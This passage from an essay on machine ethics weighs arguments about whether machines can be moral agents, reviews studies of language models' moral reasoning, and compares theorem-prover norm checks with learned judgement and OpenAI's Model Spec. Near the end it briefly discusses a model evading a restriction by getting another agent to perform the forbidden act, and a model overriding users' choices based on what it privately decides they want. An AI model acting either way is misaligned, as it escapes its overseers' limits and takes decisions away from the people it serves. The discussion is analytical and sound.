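2. Acting for a reason requires certain mental states, such as believing that a fact counts in favour of the act.
3. Machines have no such states.
4. So a machine cannot decide for the right reasons, however good its decisions are, and this counts against letting it decide.

They compare the machine with a sociopathic soldier, whom many people would be uneasy about sending to war even if he killed only legitimate targets. But they accept that machines might be worth using if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

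The third premise looks plausible when applied to a theorem prover. Storing the formula that Clara consented does not seem enough for the prover to believe it, since a filing cabinet can hold her signed consent form without believing anything. Semler replies that beliefs, desires and intentions do not require consciousness. On a common view, a state counts as a belief because of its role, such as combining with desires to produce action. An agent that believes helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and therefore helps, acts for a moral reason even if it feels nothing.

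The prover alone still falls short of this standard because it has no desires. A larger system might qualify if it represented Clara's fear, treated it as a reason for silence and kept silent for that reason. The dispute would then be about whether playing the right role is enough to make a state a belief, an old question in the philosophy of mind that better software will not answer.

Purves and his colleagues also argue that nobody can program moral judgement, because morality cannot be reduced to rules. This applies the particularists' claim about codifiability to machines. Semler answers that the difficulty lies in how people program machines, and that an artificial agent could deliberate without codified rules, much as humans do. This answer may work for a language model, but not for a theorem prover, which follows codified rules.

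Another reply accepts that machines have no reasons but denies that this makes them worse than human soldiers. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) points out that real soldiers sometimes act for bad reasons, and argues that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reason is preferable to troops who are only likely to act for the right one. This is a good point about whether to send soldiers or weapons, but it does not address the claim about competence, because a machine that cannot act from hatred may also be unable to act from concern.

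### Whether moral agency needs feeling

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, bases her objection on sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. A moral zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a human moral agent but feels nothing. It gives to charity without satisfaction and betrays friends without guilt. Véliz thinks that such a creature would not be a moral agent, and that algorithms resemble it in the respect that matters:

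1. Moral agents act for moral reasons and answer for what they do.
2. To act for a moral reason, one has to value something, such as another person's not being hurt.
3. Only a being that can feel can value anything.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz denies that there could be an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense that was not also a full one. Suppose Anna asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to Anna's reason, because it has no idea what pain is like. Similarly, a robot that carries someone's shopping is following an instruction, and the strain in the person's arms means nothing to it.

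Semler argues against the third premise. People have one concept of pain from feeling it and another that they apply to others. The second includes the facts that pain is bad and that those in pain want it to stop. She thinks this second concept is enough to know one's obligations. People who have never been refugees can understand why being a refugee matters morally. People can also see that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they cannot imagine what its suffering is like.

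Véliz answers examples of this kind by saying that one needs to have felt only *some* pain, not every pain, to imagine the rest. Semler admits that all the people in her examples are conscious and that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her view is partly speculative. But she questions how having felt some pain could be enough to understand other kinds. Someone who has been sad does not understand depression just because of that, and might offend a depressed person by claiming to.

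Véliz and Semler both use psychopaths as evidence. Véliz takes them to show that intelligence without moral feeling does not produce moral agency. Semler replies that psychopaths may be bad moral agents, or may lack agency because of other deficits in how they govern themselves. This evidence is too ambiguous to settle whether moral agency requires moral feeling.

In Clara's case, feeling is one way to reach the right verdict. Ben may notice her fear because he has been afraid himself. But a system could learn to recognise fear from bruises and anxious questions, and could represent it as a reason against telling David. Véliz's argument is therefore a weak case against a reliable machine that responds to reasons. It is stronger on motivation, because it is hard to say what it would mean for something to matter to a machine that nothing can please or hurt. Semler answers that a machine could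 desire that others be well off, but this again relies on defining desire by its role.

Véliz also claims that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it reasons, only program it. Language models make this doubtful, since they often change a recommendation when a user points out something they overlooked. Experiments can help to determine whether a model changes its answer because of the reason or because of how the user phrased it.

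### Standing behind a judgement

Machines might also lack the standing to give moral advice. *Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) gives the example of Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma. If treatment stops, Zack will die and his organs could save three people. If it continues, he will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam installs an app that predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, does what it suggests and sleeps soundly.

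Sparrow thinks that Adam has behaved foolishly, even if the advice was right. Nobody would criticise a man who used an app to calculate his mortgage payments, or who followed a good mechanic's advice about his car. Sparrow draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to explain the difference:

1. A moral dilemma belongs to a particular person, who remains responsible for the decision whatever advice he takes.
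2. How much weight moral advice deserves depends partly on who gives it, and on whether that person's life and manner show that they understand what is at stake.
3. Machines have no such lives, and no faces or voices in which others could see the difference between wisdom and glibness.
4. So machines have no moral authority. Nor can they face dilemmas of their own, since it makes no sense to suppose that they feel remorse.

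The first premise is convincing, because Adam cannot excuse himself later by blaming the app. The second premise is true of some advice, such as a widow's advice about grief, but Sparrow himself allows that other advice is equally good from any source. Explaining a moral theory or pointing out a medical fact can help Adam whether it comes from a friend or a book.

A formal proof is an extreme case of advice that does not depend on its source, because a reader can check every step. The choice of premises is still personal. If the hospital's prover shows that a disclosure is permitted, someone has to be able to say of the norm behind that result, "I think this norm is right, and I will answer for it". Sparrow's argument therefore counts heavily against Adam's app, which he obeys without thinking, and much less against a prover whose premises he reads and accepts.

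Sparrow's third premise also implies that nobody could tell a wise machine from a foolish one. That seems too strong, because people could compare two machines' advice over many cases and see which machine more often noticed what mattered. Such a record would support trust in their reliability, but it would not make either capable of remorse.

### Agency without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whose view Véliz discusses as the opposite of her own, accept that machines may have no inner life but argue that they can still be moral agents. They distinguish moral *accountability* from moral *responsibility*, which people usually conflate. An agent is accountable for some good or evil if it is the source of it. To be responsible, it must also have the right intentions. In their view, moral agency requires only accountability, which makes what they call "mind-less morality" possible.

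This is useful when something goes wrong. If the hospital's software gives David Clara's location, investigators can identify the software as the source of the harm and correct it or switch it off without first deciding whether it has a mind. They may also find that no person intended the harm or acted carelessly.

Véliz objects that calling something a moral agent implies that it can be evaluated as responsible. Independence from human control is not enough, since a tornado has that too. She also worries that treating algorithms as agents would let the people who build and use them escape blame. This worry is reasonable and calls for care with the word "agent", but it is not evidence about what machines lack. Floridi and Sanders could reply that their distinction protects against the problem, because finding the source of a harm leaves open who is responsible for it.

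Finding the responsible person may be difficult. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), traditional accounts usually describe a human agent whose actions have direct and well-defined consequences. In Clara's case, one person wrote the norm, another chose the predicates, a manager installed the system and a clerk acted on its verdict. Blaming the machine does not settle which of them is responsible. Véliz calls locking up a robot mere theatre, because a robot does not value freedom. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot would need to interpret and respond to human blame, because it will sometimes make mistakes. Blame would then be a way to correct the robot, but nobody would have answered for the harm.

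Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen treat sensitivity to moral considerations as a matter of degree, without a single line dividing agents from mere tools. The hospital's prover becomes more sensitive when someone adds a norm about fear, and would become more so if it could ask for missing information. This view suits engineers, who can improve a system without settling whether it is a moral agent. But the scale measures reliability and responsiveness to reasons, and a machine can move up it without getting any closer to being responsible.

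### Testing language models

Experimenters can test both reliability and responsiveness to reasons, but many tests measure only reliability. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar survey existing evaluations of language models and find that these give too much weight to verdicts and too little to the quality of the reasoning.

In 2026 Haas and colleagues proposed in *Nature* how to distinguish moral competence from good imitation. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, describes the proposal with comments from one of the co-authors, the philosopher Joshua May. *Performance* means producing morally appropriate answers, while *competence* means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The proposal deals with several obstacles:

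- **Memory:** models have read most published dilemmas, along with people's comments on them. Testers therefore need new cases, including some where the answer that a model would guess people want is wrong.
- **Brittleness:** a model may give opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Testers should vary the wording and the format.
- **Relevance:** lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, whereas it makes no difference whether the lie is on a Monday or a Tuesday. Testers should change relevant and irrelevant details separately and see which ones affect the answer.
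- **Pluralism:** norms differ between cultures, so there may have to be different tests for different places.

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* also found evidence of brittleness, in that very small changes to the labels in a prompt could change the conclusions about a model's moral preferences.

The test of relevance is the most informative because it applies Semler's criterion of whether the agent would have decided differently if the relevant facts had differed. It cannot show that a model *understands* why surprise parties are an exception, and it does not bear on sentience or remorse. May thinks current systems lack moral competence but future ones might have it.

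*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can identify what matters in a moral dilemma. In the first experiment, six models and a group of lay people answered questions about 12 published dilemmas, and 590 raters compared the answers in pairs. No model did worse than the lay people on any of five skills, which included identifying relevant features and noticing missing information.

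The second experiment used 12 new stories, which contained irrelevant details and avoided words like "steal" that signal a moral problem. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than lay people at identifying relevant features. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the estimates imply that raters would prefer its answer to a lay person's about 41% of the time, down from 53% in the first experiment.

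The drop is suggestive, but the new stories differed from the old ones in several ways, so the loss of familiar material might explain it as much as the added noise does. Kilov and colleagues also compared the models with the best human answer to each story, which made the test harder for the models. Much stronger models have since replaced all six.

In the second experiment, professional philosophers did no better than lay people on any of the skills. They have more practice than most people in deriving conclusions from stated principles, so the result is some evidence that good moral judgement does not depend on this practice. However, the raters were not philosophers and may not have rewarded this kind of reasoning.

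### Lists of considerations and open-ended answers

More recent results are more favourable to the models, depending on the task. *MOREBENCH* (2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, philosophers wrote criteria that a good analysis should meet, and an automated judge checks a model's analysis against each criterion. Even leading models missed many of the criteria.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this comparison was unfair, because the philosophers had to list considerations while the models had to write an open-ended analysis. They gave the models the philosophers' task on 100 of the dilemmas. The table shows scores against the philosophers' lists, as weighted percentages:

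| Model | Open-ended analysis | Model's own list of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

They also found that about 44% of the philosophers' work broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting it to follow the rule raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

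Zhu and Lazar conclude that models have far more knowledge of what matters morally than their open-ended answers show. This conclusion calls for some caution, because LLaMA 3.1 8B's list scored higher than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. Either even small models have most of the relevant moral knowledge, as Zhu and Lazar believe, or a model can satisfy the judge with a long list without much discernment. The models' lists also contained more than twice as many unique considerations as the philosophers', which is an advantage only if the additional considerations matter.

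Listing considerations is also only part of moral reasoning, which includes weighing them and deciding. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing criteria and organising an answer are different abilities. The cases were already written up as dilemmas, so they did not test whether a model would notice a moral problem among irrelevant details.

### What a prover adds to a language model

In a system that combines a language model with a prover, the language model has to identify the relevant facts, because it writes the formulas. If it leaves out Clara's fear, the prover cannot put it back, and the proof will make the mistaken verdict look more authoritative. The formulas are like the tidy dilemmas in Kilov and colleagues' first experiment, because someone has already removed whatever they thought irrelevant.

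The prover makes some failures easier to find. Testers could give the system Clara's story, then the same story set on a different day of the week, then the original with the signs of fear removed. Only removing the signs of fear should alter the formulas that bear on the verdict. Since the same formulas always have the same consequences, a verdict that should have changed and didn't points to a fault in the translation or in the norms. With a language model alone, testers would find it much harder to tell whether the model failed to detect the fear or detected it and gave it too little weight.

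Tests of the formal part would also need new stories. Although a prover is not trained on internet text, people can fit its axioms to familiar cases, as Singh did with the tests for her Kantian system. Success on those cases is then no better evidence of competence than a memorised answer.

Zhu and Lazar's results suggest a further precaution. Before writing any formulas, the model could list every consideration that might bear on the case and then match each one to a predicate. In Clara's case, "she may be afraid of him" would have no match, and the system could stop and call Ben. This would let someone accountable for the decision consider what the vocabulary can't express, but only if the model had listed fear as a consideration. The prover would still have no understanding of fear, and none of these studies tested such a design.

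## Whether machines should reason from formal moral principles

In Clara's case, the hospital could let software check each disclosure against written norms, or it could leave every disclosure to people like Ben. Researchers disagree about whether anyone should use a theorem prover for moral decisions, even when they agree about what it can do.

### Four positions

*Logicists* want people to state the norms explicitly and the machine to prove that an action complies with them before taking it. Selmer Bringsjord, who helped automate the doctrine of double effect, takes this position, as do Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre. Their main reason is control. In critical settings, Benzmüller and colleagues care more about whether an action passes the check than about how the planner arrived at it.

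Dyoub and colleagues describe an earlier logicist proposal for robots that look after two hospital patients. One patient is on life support, and his organs could help five other people. The other needs very expensive pain medication. The designers wrote several candidate codes of ethics. Under the harshest, the robots would end the first patient's life and delay the second's medication, and under the kindest they would do neither. A theorem prover helped decide which code the robots should follow. If the robots' reasoning failed, they were to stop and ask a person. The prover can derive the consequences of each code, but somebody still has to judge that killing a patient for his organs is unacceptable.

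Other researchers want machines to learn moral judgement from examples. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) is about Delphi, a language model that Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained on short descriptions of situations, each paired with a human judgement. Much of the material came from Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Jiang and colleagues chose this method because they thought applying ethical theories to complicated real situations was "arbitrary and simplistic".

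A third group combines learning with explicit checks. In a 2020 manifesto, Benzmüller and Lomfeld called for "reasonable machines". *Value-Oriented Ethico-Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy* (Benzmüller and Fuenmayor, 2021) describes these as machines that can exchange rational justifications for what they do. A learned system may propose a critical action, but a "governor" has to justify it before the machine carries it out. Dyoub and colleagues also favour a hybrid, in which a program learns the rules themselves from examples. Their method, inductive logic programming, needs far fewer examples than a neural network and produces rules that people can read and correct.

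Some critics doubt that anyone should build artificial moral agents. The philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins think that machine ethicists must justify building them, and that the usual reasons are not good enough. In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat, Blix and colleagues suggest that engineers could instead make AI safer while leaving moral decisions to humans, just as a seat belt protects people without understanding ethics.

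The seat belt comparison works well for some hazards. A program that cannot send records outside the hospital needs no moral reasoning to keep them there. But a seat belt does the same thing in every crash, while the right answer to David's telephone call depends on whether Clara consented freely. The sceptic can reply that Ben should take the call. That reply is strong when a person has time to decide, but weaker for software that makes thousands of decisions an hour, because its designers have to build in some policy anyway.

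### From what people judge to what is right

In the eighteenth century, David Hume complained that writers on morality move from what *is* the case to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. Talat and colleagues make a similar complaint about Delphi. Its designers called it a model of descriptive ethics, which studies what people believe. But when a user enters a new situation, Delphi returns a moral judgement, such as "This is wrong", rather than a description, such as "Most people in the sample would call this wrong".

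To get from one to the other, a machine needs a further premise:

∀x(MostCondemn x → Wrong x)

The inference is valid with this premise, but the premise is false. Talat and colleagues point out that most people in some parts of Europe hold prejudiced views about Roma, and that many Americans once defended slavery. They contrast moral judgement with a contest Francis Galton described in 1907, in which the average of people's guesses at an ox's weight came very close. Scales could confirm the weight, but nothing similar exists for confirming a moral judgement.

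They go further and call it a category error to treat morality like the weight of an ox. The objection to averaging does not depend on this claim. Averaging would be unreliable even if every moral question had a correct answer, because an average is accurate when people's errors mostly cancel out, and errors from a shared prejudice do not.

Olson cites this kind of argument to support the view that machine ethics has to start from moral axioms and cannot work purely from examples. An axiom such as "Lying is wrong" already contains a moral claim, so a proof that uses it doesn't have to derive "ought" from "is". But a designer has to choose the axiom, and if the only reason for choosing it is that most people accept it, the designer has relied on the same premise as Delphi.

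Designers of formal theories also rely on people's judgements. Users of LogiKEy revise a theory when it implies something absurd, and Singh tested her Kantian system partly against moral intuitions. They can answer the is–ought objection by saying that a judgement may be evidence for an axiom without implying it, much as an observation supports a scientific theory. That seems right, but Delphi's designers could say the same of their training data. So although the objection is a good reason not to treat a survey as a proof, it gives little reason to prefer axioms to learning.

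Another advantage of axioms is that people can find them and object to them. Nobody can find the premise about what most people condemn inside Delphi. The ability to object matters to Talat and colleagues, who argue that moral views improve through open disagreement and that people need a right to contest the norms others apply to them.

Olson hoped to avoid a list of axioms about particular acts by using Kant's universal law. The rule that a contradiction makes a maxim impermissible is itself a moral principle, so this approach doesn't derive "ought" from "is", even though its other premises are facts, such as how trust works. Someone can accept all those facts and every step about willing and still ask why the contradiction makes the act wrong.

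Learning also depends on choices that cannot be settled by the data. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, argues that designers must decide in advance what counts as success and what the system may assume about its examples. Such decisions can go wrong, as when Delphi called drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is good medical advice but not a moral judgement. Similarly, "Should I do my homework?" can be a question about one's desires, goals or the rules. A system trained on all such answers together treats them as one kind of judgement.

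### Whose principles?

The people who labelled the data behind Delphi were mostly white and lived in the United States. A broader sample would represent more views, but it would not remove the need to combine them, and combining reasonable views can produce an unreasonable result. Suppose that three members of staff review what happened after the hospital told David where Clara was:

| | Telling a relative without the patient's free consent is wrong | Clara's consent was not free | Telling David was wrong |
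|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | yes | yes | yes |
| Doctor | yes | no | no |
| Manager | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. If someone entered the majority's answers as formulas, a prover would derive "False" immediately. A model that learned from the same answers might reproduce the conflict without anyone noticing. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) mentions the related criticism that training methods for language models leave the values unstated and mix conflicting views.

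An alternative is to keep the different views separate. Benzmüller and colleagues discuss a smart home that holds a set of norms for each stakeholder and searches for an agreement when these conflict. In HOL, one could give the permission operator P an extra argument for the source of the norms, and accept a proposal φ only if every stakeholder's norms permit it:

∀s(Stakeholder s → P s φ)

A machine can sometimes make a decision without determining which moral principles are best. If the law, the owner and the insurer all permit a smart home to delete a recording, it can do so without ranking their principles. Similarly, a designer can run one case under a utilitarian and a Kantian theory, and if both give the same verdict, the dispute between them makes no practical difference to that case.

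But suppose a vase disappears while a visitor is in the house. The law requires the home to erase its recording of the visitor, who never consented, and the insurer requires it to keep the recording as evidence. Neither erasing nor keeping the recording passes the test. The home could give priority to the law, count votes or ask the owner, but each of these procedures is itself a principle that people could dispute. The formula also leaves out the visitor unless someone has listed the visitor as a stakeholder. Representing several theories side by side shows where people disagree and prevents one party's norms from being treated as everyone's, but it does not determine who should prevail.

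### Does a proof explain a decision?

Dyoub and colleagues think that a machine needs to explain its decisions as well as make good ones, and that logic suits this because people find its rules easy to understand. This is plausible for a short rule about consent, but less so for a formula that quantifies over all properties or for the list of facts that Sledgehammer returns. A person or a language model has to put such a proof into ordinary words, and a model can make the same kinds of mistakes doing this as it can when translating words into formulas.

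Suppose the hospital's software has a norm about fear and refuses to tell David where Clara is. David could ask four things:

- Which norm did the software apply?
- Which facts did it use?
- What would have changed the result?
- Why does the hospital have this norm?

The hospital can answer the first two questions with a proof, and the third by changing the facts and running the provers again. It cannot answer the fourth from the proof, because the norm is one of the premises. In this case the hospital should not show David the proof, since another premise is that Clara is afraid of him. Proofs may therefore be more useful to an inspector or a court than to the people a decision affects.

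Explaining why an action was permissible also differs from explaining why the machine chose it. A care home's planning software might propose closing a wing to save money, and a separate ethical reasoner might then prove that the closure breaks no norm. Residents who read the proof would learn that the home was allowed to close the wing, but not that it did so to save money.

Benzmüller and Fuenmayor criticise systems that explain their actions only afterwards, because an explanation given after a disaster cannot prevent it. Their governor avoids this problem by requiring a proof before an action can go ahead. But anyone who wants to know the machine's actual reasons for an action still has to investigate the planner.

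### Moral reasoning against the clock

A machine may also have to decide before it can finish a proof. Computer scientists usually call a problem *tractable* if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square. Exponential growth is much worse. With n yes-or-no facts there are 2ⁿ possible combinations. A computer that checks a billion combinations a second needs about one second for 30 facts, 13 days for 50 and 37 years for 60. (Stenseke, who uses a similar example about choosing a salad, gives the last figure as 37 billion years, which is a slip.)

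Stenseke collects results about the worst cases for many kinds of moral reasoning. These are some of the results for logic:

| Logic | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| A defeasible deontic logic with very simple formulas | tractable |
| Propositional logic | NP-complete: no known method avoids exponential growth |
| Input/output logic | at least as hard as propositional logic |
| The modal logics K, T and S4, which are close relatives of SDL | PSPACE-complete: probably harder still |
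| First-order logic | undecidable |
| A deontic logic with a "stit" operator for agency | undecidable |

The tractable logic in the first row can apply "obligatory" and "permitted" only to simple statements and their negations. It could not express universalisability or most of the other principles that led researchers to use HOL.

Stenseke concludes from these results, and from others about planning, probability and learning, that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This is convincing if a perfect machine has to find the best answer to every problem quickly. But no person meets that standard either, and Stenseke recommends aiming for the best decisions that limited resources allow. The worst cases that make these problems hard can also be rare.

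Stenseke also suggests, more sceptically, that no moral language can be decidable as long as people disagree about what moral terms mean. This does not follow. If two hospitals defined "free consent" differently, people would have a reason to argue about which definition was better, but a program could still apply either one without difficulty.

Designers can do much of the reasoning in advance, for example by proving once that a general policy satisfies the norms, so that the machine only has to check whether the policy covers the present case. Or the planner could supply a proof with each proposal, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Neither method helps with a case that nobody foresaw, so the machine also needs a time limit and a rule for what to do when time runs out.

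Requiring a machine to prove that an action is permitted before taking it is a moral choice, and it makes most sense where doing nothing is safe. Under this rule, the hospital's software stays silent if it runs out of time to prove that a disclosure is permitted, which protects Clara. But a self-driving ambulance that has to prove each manoeuvre is permitted might stop in the road while its patient dies.

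This favours learned judgement less than it may appear to. A trained model produces answers quickly, but training can also be intractable, and a quick answer may be wrong. Stenseke acknowledges that learning systems often work much better in practice than the theory suggests, but so do theorem provers.

### Principles in ordinary language

AI companies mostly guide their models with principles written in ordinary language rather than formulas. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework" for how its models should behave, but "formal" here means official. OpenAI trains its models to follow the document and does not use a theorem prover to derive verdicts from it.

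OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. It now has five values, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026): faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI removed much of the detailed style guidance and kept firm safety boundaries. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully meet the new standard, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

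A chain of command determines which instructions take priority. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that users can explicitly override some of the principles, and that context alone can override the weakest guidelines. A logicist would recognize these as defeasible rules with priorities, much like Horty's, but would object that nobody can check whether the five values are consistent with the boundaries, or prove what the document requires in a particular case. Training makes a model more likely to comply, but it does not check each action before the model performs it.

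Trying to formalise the document could still be useful. One new provision is that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden act. Let m be the model, and let α range over kinds of act, which, as in Singh's system, are functions from agents to propositions. A first attempt is

∀α(F(α m) → F(∃b Gets m (α b)))

Under the formula, a model that may not do something also may not get anyone else to do it. This is too strong, since a model that may not prescribe medicine may surely book an appointment with a doctor who will. The provision must therefore concern either acts that are restricted no matter who performs them or delegation *in order to evade* a restriction. The formula makes this ambiguity clear, while a reader of the English sentence could easily miss it.

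A critic of codified rules, such as a particularist, would instead conclude from the same example that people understand "do not get around restrictions" well enough to see that booking the appointment is fine, and that each more precise version will probably need another exception. This critic would welcome the greater role for judgement but might doubt that the revision goes far enough. Mowshowitz considers the new document similar in practice to the old one. He thinks it still consists of rules and principles of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue.

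The critic would also care more about the examples than about the list of values. Aristotle thought that practical wisdom comes from experience of particular cases, so he did not expect to find it in the young. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. A model most needs to learn from difficult cases if it has to use judgement where the rules give no answer.

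Judgement also creates a risk, which the Model Spec addresses. A model that follows instructions too literally will fail in situations its users did not foresee, but a model that privately decides what they "really" want takes the decision away from them. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but it should not act as if its prediction were their decision. A useful formula for when to speak up is hard to imagine. A firm boundary, such as never sending a patient's records outside the hospital, suits a formal check much better, because people can agree beforehand on what would violate it and the machine can safely do nothing while it waits for a proof.
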